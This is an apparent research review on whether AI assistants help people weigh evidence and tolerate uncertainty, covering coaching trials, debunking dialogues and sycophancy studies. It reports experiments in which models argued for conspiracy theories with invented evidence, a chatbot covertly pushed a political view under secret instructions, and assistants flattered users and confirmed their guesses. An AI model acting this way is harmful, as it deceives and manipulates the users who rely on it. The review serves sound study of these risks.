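The wrong summary clearly misled people, but it is less clear whether the coach protected them. Bink and colleagues say that the coached group matched the search-only group because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.043, with a threshold of 0.0125 for testing four hypotheses). But the coached group scored 14 percentage points lower, and a trial of this size cannot show that the two groups were equal. The coached group's nine-point lead over the group that had the summary but no coach could also be due to chance. No group had the coach without the wrong summary, so the trial doesn't show how coaching affects an ordinary search.

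Part of the problem was time. Conversations with the coach lasted three minutes on average, and nearly everyone had one before searching. The researchers had expected the whole study to take about seven minutes and paid a flat £1, so participants had little reason to stay longer. Discussing how to check sources left them less time to check any, and fewer than half of the coached group opened a search result.

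Only 42% of the coached group opened at least one result, compared with 64% of the group that saw only the summary, which matters if reading the results helps. Across the trial, people who opened at least one were right 62% of the time, and those who opened none were right 40% of the time. People chose for themselves whether to click, so some of this 22-point gap may reflect diligence, and some reflects which group they were in. If opening a result did add 22 points, the coached group's lower rate of opening them would have lowered its score by about five points relative to the summary-only group. The coached group still scored nine points higher, so the coaching may have helped people resist the wrong summary but also made them less likely to read the evidence.

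More reading would not have been enough, however. Result snippets with only a "yes" answer, meaning the treatment works, were about twice as common as snippets with only a "no". When people's first click was on one of these two types, they chose a "yes" 97% of the time. This may explain why 89% got melatonin right, but only 42% got antioxidants right and 33% traction. The coach could not see anyone's searches or results, so it could not point out that a user had read only one side. A coach that could see them might have suggested opening a result with the opposite answer, which would take seconds.

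The coached group's lower confidence could be due to chance (p = 0.30), though Bink and colleagues interpret it as a possible sign of humility. The group that saw only the wrong summary is more worrying, because its members were almost as confident as the searchers but were right far less often.

Participants were divided about being coached. One said, "It made me think rather than just searching without thinking." Another told the chatbot, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Many wanted an option to get a straight answer. Bink and colleagues hope that teaching a skill will benefit people after they no longer have the tool. One slow session could be worth it if the next ten searches went better. They acknowledge that a single session cannot show whether the benefit lasts.

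### Explanations turned into questions

An assistant can also put the relevant information into the question itself. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which the system asks whether a patient's headache implies flu, instead of telling the user that it does. The user still learns which symptom the system relied on, but has to judge the inference.

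In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether arguments about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some got no help, some got explanations from an AI system that was always correct, and some got the AI's points as questions. The questions made people better at spotting flawed arguments than the explanations or no help did. According to the MIT Media Lab, where the researchers worked, the questions also made people more eager to check the information against other sources.

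This is encouraging, because people did better when they had to do some of the reasoning than when a reliable system did it for them. But the AI had already found the weak step and asked about it, which is a strong hint, and people who do well with such hints may do no better without them. Checking logic is also a narrower skill than weighing evidence. A conclusion either follows from its premises or it doesn't, whereas a study on wine and heart disease can be informative and still leave the question open. Spotting more flawed arguments also counts as better judgment only if people don't start rejecting sound ones.

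The drinker, for example, might be asked, "If light drinkers also eat better, do their healthier hearts show that wine is protective?" This question takes a few seconds to read and contains the main objection to the conventional studies. The coach in the search trial, by contrast, asked people how they would judge a source before they had any sources to judge. That difference could explain why one design improved performance and the other did not, although the tasks differed too much to be sure.

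Nobody yet knows which questions work best. Fischer and colleagues sort them by what they probe, such as assumptions, reasons or overlooked alternatives, but leave testing them to later experiments. They also describe a study in which doctors saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. This did little to improve the doctors' accuracy, but they valued the chance to reflect and became more confident in their decisions. Microsoft's design guidance, *AI-framed questioning*, recommends questions like Danry's but warns that measures against overreliance (following an AI when it is wrong) can backfire. It advises designers to test these measures with the system's actual users.

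## Conversations that argue against a false belief

Danry's questions left the last step of the reasoning to the user, but in a debunking dialogue the assistant does the reasoning itself. Researchers instruct it to argue, with facts, against a false belief the user holds. Thousands of people have taken part in these dialogues, and there is good evidence that the dialogues change beliefs. Their effect on tolerance for uncertainty is much less clear, because the main outcome is nearly always a single rating of how likely the belief is to be true.

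Most of the experiments concern belief in conspiracy theories. Psychologists have often assumed that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet a need, such as the need for certainty or control.

### How a debunking dialogue works

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too generic. Believers often know a lot about their theory and hold it for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal misses most of those reasons. A language model can respond to whatever a person brings up.

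A participant first describes, in her own words, a conspiracy theory she finds convincing and the evidence that persuaded her. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condenses the theory into one sentence. She then rates her confidence that the sentence is true, from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true).

The model then receives the theory, her reasons and her rating, and addresses her reasons in its first reply. If she thinks the moon landing was staged because the flag seems to wave, the model can explain that a rod along the top held the flag out. After three rounds, which took about eight minutes on average, she rates the same sentence again. The control group talked with the model about unrelated subjects, much the same ones that Mahjabin and Baten later used.

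The model starts out opposed to the user's belief. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, quotes the instruction behind a public website that Costello, Pennycook and Rand set up to offer the same kind of dialogue. The instruction labels the user's belief "epistemically fraught" and tells the model to persuade the user to give it up, although it also asks for a conversation in which people can reflect. This is harmless when the belief is that the moon landing was faked. But when Dollman tried the website with the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, the model argued against that too. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions about the virus's origin, so an undecided user would have heard the case for only one side.

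### The *Science* experiment and its correction

In the first of two main experiments, belief fell by 21% after the debunking dialogue and by 1% after the unrelated one. The difference was 16.8 points on the 100-point scale (d = 1.15), compared with 12.3 points in the second experiment (d = 0.79). The dialogue also reduced belief among people who rated the theory as extremely important to their view of the world, though the effect was smaller, about 6 points.

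Costello, Pennycook and Rand contacted the first group again after 10 days and two months, and found no significant change in belief since the conversation ended. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the estimated effect would still have been 12.7 points.

Belief in other conspiracy theories fell as well. Participants in the first experiment rated 15 well-known theories before and after the conversation. Their average belief in theories they had not discussed fell by 3 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 in the control group (d = 0.21). For the theories that a participant had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 in the control group, and most of that difference remained two months later.

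A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. The persuasion in this study therefore came from almost entirely accurate information.

The paper appeared in *Science* in September 2024 and won a major prize from the journal's publisher in February 2026. In June 2026 the journal issued an expression of concern, a formal warning that readers should wait for an investigation. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, reports that the analysis had not applied the participant screening rules as the article described, and that the public dataset contained extra rows that a programming error had spliced together. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had reported the problems to the journal themselves, and said a corrected analysis gave results with the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

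The corrected data came out on 29 September 2026, in an update to the archive *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They cover 748 screened participants in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation, whereas the original article reported 2,190 participants. The revised summary still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months and extended to unrelated conspiracy theories. The more detailed figures above come from the original article, so the corrected values may differ in their decimals.

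Other researchers' results also make it unlikely that the errors created the effect. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students at Dartmouth College have reproduced the findings in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots lower belief in conspiracy theories about health.

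Results are more mixed outside paid studies. Dollman found that among visitors to the public website who finished the dialogue and shared their data, 61% became less sure of their theory, 23% didn't change and 17% became surer. The data had no control group, most of the visitors were highly educated Democrats, and some were probably joking. The paid experiments report averages, which can hide a minority who become surer of their belief because of the conversation.

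### Why the dialogues change beliefs

*Just the Facts* tested eight versions of the dialogue on 1,297 people. The effect persisted when the researchers told participants that the AI was trying to change their minds, when they asked participants to debate it, when the model kept its answers short, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. The one version that failed had the model try to persuade people without presenting any evidence against their belief.

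Facts alone are not enough, however. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested a dialogue with a language model against a fixed list of information and an unrelated chat. The first study recruited people who held conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and a later one recruited people who held them about the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. In both studies, the dialogue lowered belief by about 7 points more than the unrelated chat did (d = 0.38 and 0.37). It also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list did, so reading the list can have lowered belief by only about one point. The dialogue seems to work better because it responds to each person's own reasons for the belief.

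Both effects are roughly half the size of those in the *Science* paper, possibly because little evidence exists in the first days after an attack. The first study took place 3 to 11 days after the event, and the second after 6 to 8 days. An earlier version of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold* reported the first study with 789 people.

Here, evidence on the question is still coming in. Someone who tolerates uncertainty might doubt the conspiracy theory and also wait before accepting every detail of the official account. In the Kirk study, the dialogue increased people's trust in the official explanation. That trust may have been justified, but gaining it is different from learning to wait for more evidence.

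People might also listen to an AI because it seems neutral, or because admitting a mistake to a machine is less embarrassing. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an expert and others that they were talking to an AI, though everyone talked to GPT-4o. Neither the label nor a more human tone made a significant difference. In the expert group, 45% later wrote about their partner in a way that showed they thought it was human, while 21% suspected an AI.

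Boissin and colleagues also studied false beliefs that don't involve a plot, such as pseudoscientific claims. Confidence in these fell by 5 points, compared with 10 points for conspiracy theories. The 5-point drop may be a better guide to everyday questions about diet or medicine, though it could be slightly too large because the experiment had no control group that talked about something else.

Ballot and colleagues disagree about the effect of the AI label. They conclude that chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs despite being perceived as AI, which suggests that the same arguments would be more persuasive coming from a person. On either account, most of the effect comes from the arguments.

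Tailoring the dialogue to a person's values adds little. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 American presidential election. One version of the dialogue addressed their specific claims, and another also appealed to their values. Both versions reduced confidence in the claims more than an unrelated conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly.

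In a preregistered experiment with 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic theory, a dialogue with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief in the theory substantially more than two control conditions did. This happened even though such theories are bound up with hostility towards a group, which might seem to make them harder to shift. Participants who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to view them more favourably.

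The arguments still need a willing audience. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* examined what happens when people come to see a model as politically biased. After the stronger of two treatments, participants found the model less persuasive (d = −0.31) and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their own opinions (d = −0.20). The second result matters more for tolerance, since people who avoid challenges will see less conflicting evidence.

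### When the assistant argues for the conspiracy

If people weigh evidence well, they should be easier to argue out of a false theory than into one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned an AI model to argue for or against the theory. In every experiment except the third, they also allowed the model to invent evidence.

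The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safety training, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with an instruction to use only accurate arguments. The fourth compared four of the most advanced models of the time.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
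| GPT-4o without safety training | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, arguing for a theory raised people's belief in it about as much as arguing against it lowered their belief, although roughly nine in ten of the theories were false. People's initial uncertainty did not protect them. They also rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and its arguments as stronger. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people found it collaborative partly because it agreed with a theory they already half believed.

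Some results suggested that the model was more persuasive when it argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Nobody had started above 75, so everyone in that 16% ended at 35 or below.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share them. After arguments against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by at most 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Some people who had raised their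 rating of the theory may still have had doubts or worried about their reputation.

#### Requiring the model to be accurate

Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for the theory by roughly two thirds and left the effect of arguing against it about the same. Part of the reduction came from the model not following instructions. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for the theory, it made no real attempt, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it brought in the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in that 15%.

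The instruction also reduced the model's effect when it did argue for the theory, to 64% of the standard model's. The model still persuaded people largely by selecting true statements that pointed in one direction and leaving out the context. Someone could argue that wine is healthy in the same way, by citing only the studies that found less heart disease among light drinkers, describing each one correctly, and never mentioning breast cancer or the genetic studies.

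This is a bigger problem for open questions than for conspiracy theories. A model arguing for a false theory tends to run out of true statements that support it, which may be why the accurate model so often stopped arguing for it. When the evidence conflicts, plenty of true statements support each side, so a model that never lies could probably push a user either way. None of these experiments tested that directly.

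GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, behaved much like the accurate GPT-4o without any special instruction. When told to promote a theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of cases and refused in 15.6%. Belief fell by 14 points on average. Developers can therefore build a model that resists such instructions, though the other three models in this experiment nearly always complied.

#### Correcting people afterwards

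Everyone who had heard arguments for a theory then read a warning that the AI might have used false information. They also had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the first. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its original level.

One participant began with a 49% belief in the theory that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Her rating rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction. This case is extreme, but it shows that a rating taken after one conversation may be a poor measure of how well someone judges evidence.

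The average result has a more favourable interpretation. By Bayes' rule, a participant who learned only that the arguments for the theory were worthless should return to her original belief, not fall below it. But the second conversation also gave participants new facts, such as that the trails behind aircraft are condensation, which justify some further fall. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard arguments against the theory received the same kind of correction, and their belief stayed down. So participants did not automatically reverse themselves whenever someone corrected the AI.

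Every participant who had heard arguments for a theory received a correction immediately. A user who picks up a false belief at home may never get one, or may get one months later, and the experiments don't show whether it would still work by then.

### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

In all these dialogues the model argues openly about one subject, but an assistant that people use every day could also push a view quietly, a little at a time. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they assigned some participants to an ordinary chatbot and others to one with secret instructions. For eight weeks, the second chatbot argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone,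 whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion.

Covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, a statistically significant but tiny change. The researchers had chosen basic income as the topic because they expected people to be easy to persuade on it, which makes the small effect more informative. During the final survey, some of the people who had used the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, and their views moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. However, this effect had no time to fade because the conversation took place during the survey itself.

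This fits the evidence on why debunking works. A covert persuader can argue its case only when the conversation turns to the economy or the effects of AI on society, and it can't present all its evidence without revealing its aim. For someone who wants to keep an open mind, a conversation meant to settle a question appears to matter much more than an occasional slanted remark. But basic income is only one subject, and a policy preference isn't a belief about facts. A chatbot might have more effect by subtly slanting its answers to medical questions that users ask directly.

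### More tolerance, or a different certainty?

Most participants in the *Science* study still believed their theory after the conversation, but less firmly. In the first experiment, 27% of the debunking group fell below the midpoint of the scale. Based on the figures from Boissin and colleagues, average belief among people who named a conspiracy theory appears to have fallen from about 85 to about 75.

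People became less certain, but they may not have become more tolerant of uncertainty. Anyone who moves from 85 towards a well-supported answer near zero passes through the middle of the scale. A person at 60 may have learned to leave the question open, or the model may have persuaded her only halfway. A rating of 60 is also still much too high for a false theory.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand describe participants who fell below 50 as having become uncertain. That may be true of some, such as a person who dropped from 90 to 45, but the group would also include a person who dropped from 90 to 5 and so became confident that the belief was false.

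Researchers could check part of this without a new experiment, since the public archive contains each participant's ratings. They could calculate how far each person was from 50 before and after the conversation, then count how many ended up closer to 50 and how many changed sides without getting closer. They would need to interpret the result carefully because people use 50 in different ways. Dollman points out that the slider on the public website starts at 50, so a visitor who clicks through without touching it appears undecided. Others may choose 50 whenever they feel any doubt.

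There is some evidence that participants weigh what they hear. They respond to evidence but not to persuasion without it. In *Just the Facts*, the dialogue had a larger effect on people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, as one would expect if good reasoners follow good arguments. This result also means that the dialogue does least for the people who most need to reason better, and it does not show that anyone's reasoning improved.

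Other results look more like deference to the AI. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the model argued. People also believed other conspiracy theories less after a dialogue against one theory, and more after a dialogue in favour of one. If these wider changes came from a general skill in judging evidence, a dialogue in favour of a false theory should not have increased belief in others. A simpler explanation is that people became more or less suspicious of official accounts in general.

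Political questions are closer to the open questions that tolerance for uncertainty concerns. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested a model instructed to either strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. Attempts to weaken a view made people less confident in it for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen it had no detectable effect. Lower confidence might be an improvement on contested policies, but the model was told to weaken whatever view the person held, whether or not the evidence called for it.

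In the experiments where models made people believe a theory more, participants had started out unsure. People with firm political opinions have less room to become more confident and may already have heard the supporting arguments, which could explain why the results differ.

One comparison is the dialogue's effect on true beliefs. About 1% of the cases in the *Science* study involved a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments on mind control. Belief in these did not fall significantly, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could have been a rise or fall of almost 40 points. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also put three true conspiracies on their questionnaire, which helps show whether people start dismissing everything. But all three are settled, so they can't show how people treat a question that is still open.

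A better test would give people one more piece of evidence after the dialogue and measure how much their beliefs change. Suppose the woman who drinks wine is 80% sure that a daily glass protects the heart, and an assistant argues her down to 20%. She then reads a new study whose result was three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds should rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%. If she stays at 20%, the assistant has made her certain of the opposite. If she jumps back to 80%, she is probably following whatever she read last.

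Other participants should get an equally strong study that points the other way, which should take someone at 20% down to about 8%. Without this second group, a person who had only learned to give answers near the middle could appear to reason carefully. The researchers would use each person's rating just before the new study to calculate what their rating should be after it, then compare how far the debunking and control groups were from the right answer. If the debunking group came closer, the dialogue would have improved how they weigh evidence on that subject, and the next step would be to test them on another subject.

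## How an agreeable assistant makes users more certain

In the debunking experiments, researchers told the model to disagree with the user. Without such instructions, assistants tend to agree with or flatter users regardless of the evidence. This tendency, called sycophancy, comes partly from training, because developers reward answers that people rate highly, and people like being agreed with.

Sycophancy is widespread among AI models. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. Friendliness seems to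 make this worse. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (University of Oxford, 2026) reports that models trained to sound warm were about 40% more likely to agree with users' incorrect beliefs.

Experiments only partly support the idea that assistants entrench whatever their users already think, though the theory behind it is good.

### How agreement can pass for evidence

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that a sycophantic assistant can mislead even a perfectly rational user. The user in the paper's model is mistaken only about where the assistant's examples come from, and she has no wish to be proved right.

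Suppose a jar contains either 80% red and 20% blue beads, or the reverse, and the user thinks the two equally likely. A red bead is four times as likely to come from a mostly red jar, so seeing one should raise her confidence that the jar is mostly red from 50% to 80%. She tells the assistant which kind of jar she suspects and asks it for a bead. An unbiased assistant would draw from the real jar, but the sycophantic assistant draws from a jar of the kind she named, and she treats the bead as if it came from the real one.

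If there are many such users and the real jar is mostly blue, half of them name red and half name blue, so half the beads they see are red. Users who see a red bead drop to 20% confidence in blue, and those who see a blue bead rise to 80%, so average confidence in the correct answer stays at 50%. With an unbiased assistant, 80% of users would have seen a blue bead, and the average would have risen to 68%.

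The same thing happens with any number of hypotheses. Write p(h) for the user's belief in hypothesis h, and p(d | h) for the chance of seeing example d if h is true. By Bayes' rule, her belief after seeing d is

p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / S(d)

where S(d) is the sum of p(d | h) × p(h) over all the hypotheses. S(d) is how often she expects to see d. In the model, users name each hypothesis as often as they believe it, and the assistant draws its example from the one they name, so S(d) is also how often d really turns up. To get the average belief after one reply, multiply each possible result by how often it occurs and add them up:

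average of p(h | d) = sum over d of S(d) × p(d | h) × p(h) / S(d) = p(h)

S(d) cancels, and the chances of all the possible examples under h add up to 1. The average belief is therefore unchanged, and it will stay unchanged after the next reply. The calculation doesn't use the true contents of the jar, so they cannot affect the answer.

Individual users do not stay where they started, though. Take one who keeps naming red when the jar is mostly blue. Each red bead multiplies her odds on red by four and each blue bead divides them by four. Since the assistant draws from a mostly red jar, five typical replies are four red beads and one blue:

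4 × 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 64, or odds of 64 to 1

She is now about 98% sure of something false. Five typical beads from the real jar would have left her less than 2% sure of it.

The two results are compatible because as many users go wrong as go right. If everyone sticks with their first guess, they all end up about 98% sure, and half are mistaken. Their expected Brier score worsens from 0.25, the score for answering 50%, to about 0.48. For someone trying to hold a question open, this is close to the worst possible outcome of a conversation, since she began with exactly the right amount of doubt.

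A user who knew how the assistant chose its beads would learn nothing from them and stay at 50%. The harm in this model therefore depends on the assistant passing on nothing from the real world and the user not knowing this. Either assumption may be false in real conversations.

### Guessing the rule behind 2-4-6

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. They told 557 people that a hidden rule governed sequences of three numbers and showed them 2-4-6. Each participant guessed the rule and rated how likely the guess was to be correct, from 0 to 100. In each of the next two rounds, an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 presented a new sequence, and the participant guessed and rated again.

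The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". A sequence like 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the real rule, so it seems to confirm the guess without showing which of the two is correct.

The assistant gave some participants sequences chosen to fit their guess and gave others sequences chosen to contradict it. A third group saw random even numbers from a fixed list. A fourth used the default assistant, which had no instructions about how to pick sequences.

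| Sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default assistant | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the default assistant found the rule about as rarely as those using the one instructed to confirm. People who saw random sequences found it five times as often as those using the default assistant. That comparison was exploratory, but the gap is large, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 34 percentage points.

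The study did not confirm one of its preregistered predictions, that people who saw sequences that fitted their guess would find the rule less often than people whose guesses the assistant contradicted. The rates were 8.4% and 14.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.143). A possible reason is that people can respond to a contradiction with another guess that is just as narrow. For example, the sequence 2-8-14 rules out "increases by two" but fits "increases by equal steps". Random sequences rule out many such guesses at once.

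Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1% of the random group never giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the assistant confirmed. Perhaps baffled people gave up, which would mean the confidence figures describe a slightly select group. But dropout seems unlikely to explain the difference in discovery. Even if a fifth of the random group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still be about 24%.

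The paper's abstract describes sycophantic AI as "manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt", which is rather strong for a 5.4-point rise in confidence (d = 0.24). Nearly all of the 62-point gap between the default and random groups comes from the random group's loss of confidence. Most people in that group still had the wrong rule at the end, so they were right to be unsure. The default assistant's main fault was that it never gave people a reason for doubt.

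Whether people found the rule seems to have depended on which sequences they saw, not on praise. A fifth group talked to an assistant instructed to validate their thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% of them found the rule, twice the share in the default group.

The experiment had no group that worked without an assistant, so it can't show that the default assistant was worse than no assistant. In Wason's original task, people proposed their own test sequences and overwhelmingly chose ones that fitted their guess, so someone solving the puzzle alone might have done no better than the default group. The experiment also used a rule about even numbers, which people have little personal stake in.

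### Political views and personal quarrels

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 Americans on subjects people do care about. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to validate one group's views on gun control and to challenge another's, and gave it no instructions for a third group. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

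People who talked to the validating chatbot became slightly more extreme in their views and slightly more certain of them. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports increases of 2.7 percentage points in extremity and 4 in certainty. Chatbots that disagreed with people lowered both, with extremity falling by 2.3 points relative to the control group.

So far this fits the theory, but GPT-4o without instructions did not make users' views significantly more extreme, which Rathje and colleagues had not expected. Their clear results come from a chatbot that was told to agree, and few people tell their assistant to do that.

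The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three different models, tested the effects of agreement and information separately. Some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots offered facts, while others only validated or disputed what people said. When the chatbots offered facts, people who had heard agreement ended up more extreme than people who had heard disagreement. There was no such difference when the chatbots offered no facts. Validation made conversations more enjoyable.

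Participants also consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots and thought them unbiased, while they considered the disagreeing ones highly biased. An assistant that challenges its users may moderate their views while they are willing to listen to it, but they may soon stop listening.

Cheng and colleagues found much larger effects when they studied quarrels. In two of their experiments, about 1,600 people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took that person's side or did not. In a third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model over eight turns. Everyone then rated how far they felt in the right, from 1 to 7. Agreement raised the ratings by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined cases, and by 1.04 points in the real ones.

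Agreement also made people less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right, by 0.49 points in the real conflicts. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 50% of those who had heard agreement apologised or admitted some fault, compared with 75% of the rest. People trusted the advice less when they believed it came from an AI rather than a human, but it affected them just as much.

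These numbers are harder to interpret because none of the three experiments had a neutral group. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply but found that people often took it as approval. They compared a model that affirmed people with one that disapproved of what people had done. Some of the one-point difference in the real conflicts may come from disapproval making people feel worse about themselves, and the experiment cannot show how much.

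It is also unclear who was right in the real conflicts, whereas the imagined ones at least had a verdict from the forum. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts so that people's views could change. In such a conflict, the reasonable view is often that both people were partly at fault. Judging by the published percentages, participants who used the disapproving model averaged about 4.2, near the middle of the scale, and those who used the agreeable one averaged about 5.2. An outsider who has heard only one side can't tell which average was more accurate, but the lower one makes more allowance for the other person's side. The agreeable model was less likely to mention that person's point of view at all.

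### Thirty decisions that moved the other way

The best evidence against the theory comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,510 Americans decisions from a set of 30 that other economists had assembled, so the researchers could not pick tasks to suit a particular result. The set includes estimating a tax bill, investing in shares, sharing money with a stranger, deciding how much to pay for coffee, and updating a probability after new evidence.

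Each participant faced ten of the tasks. For each one, they first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a substantial amount or towards sending little or nothing. They were then randomly assigned to decide immediately, to talk first with an assistant designed to resemble ChatGPT, or to talk first with a more sycophantic version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chats lasted about three minutes.

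The ordinary version was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't, and 62% of the arguments it gave were on the user's side. If users took these arguments at face value, the views of people with opposite leanings should have moved further apart.

The two groups moved closer together. Without a chat, their average choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the ordinary assistant narrowed that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The estimate pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, but it was at least marginally significant in only 10. The groups moved apart by a marginally significant amount only in the coffee task. On tasks with a correct answer, people also became more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations.

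Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that the assistant would drive choices apart. The effect went in the opposite direction. The survey had mentioned sycophancy before asking for predictions, which may have encouraged the wrong one.

The more sycophantic version took the user's side in 77% of its arguments, and the convergence almost disappeared (0.03 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero). Its users became no more extreme than people who had no chat, but they missed the benefit of a less agreeable assistant.

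Conlon and Schwardmann think the benefit comes from the information the assistant provides. Choices converged more when the assistant stated more facts and, on tasks with a right answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. They did not converge more when people chatted for longer or when the assistant asked more questions. These are correlations within the chat group, so they are only suggestive, but they count somewhat against the idea that a few minutes of extra reflection would have had the same effect.

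After talking to the ordinary assistant, people were also more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, both on tasks with a correct answer and on matters of taste. They were not significantly more confident that the best answer lay on the side they had first favoured, so a user can abandon her initial leaning and still become more certain. Some of the extra confidence was justified where accuracy improved, but it might not be on a question that the evidence leaves open. None of the 30 tasks rewarded people for saying that nobody knows the answer.

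Users also rated the more sycophantic version as slightly less useful and less enjoyable. In the other two studies, users preferred agreement, but they were choosing between approval and disapproval. Here, both versions already sided with the user. People may like some agreement but find more of it unhelpful.

The result probably doesn't depend on the assistant being unusually frank. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including leading ones from September 2026. All gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the assistant in the experiment.

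### How the findings might fit together

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, and Batista and Griffiths compared ordinary replies with random examples. Both comparisons show that a less agreeable source would have left people less sure of themselves, but not that people would have been better off with no assistant. Two other studies, one by Rathje and colleagues and one by Conlon and Schwardmann, included people who had no relevant chat. An ordinary assistant did not make views or choices significantly more extreme overall in either study.

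The studies largely agree that more sycophancy is worse than less. For example, *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that among novices solving problems, a less sycophantic chatbot turned more wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones.

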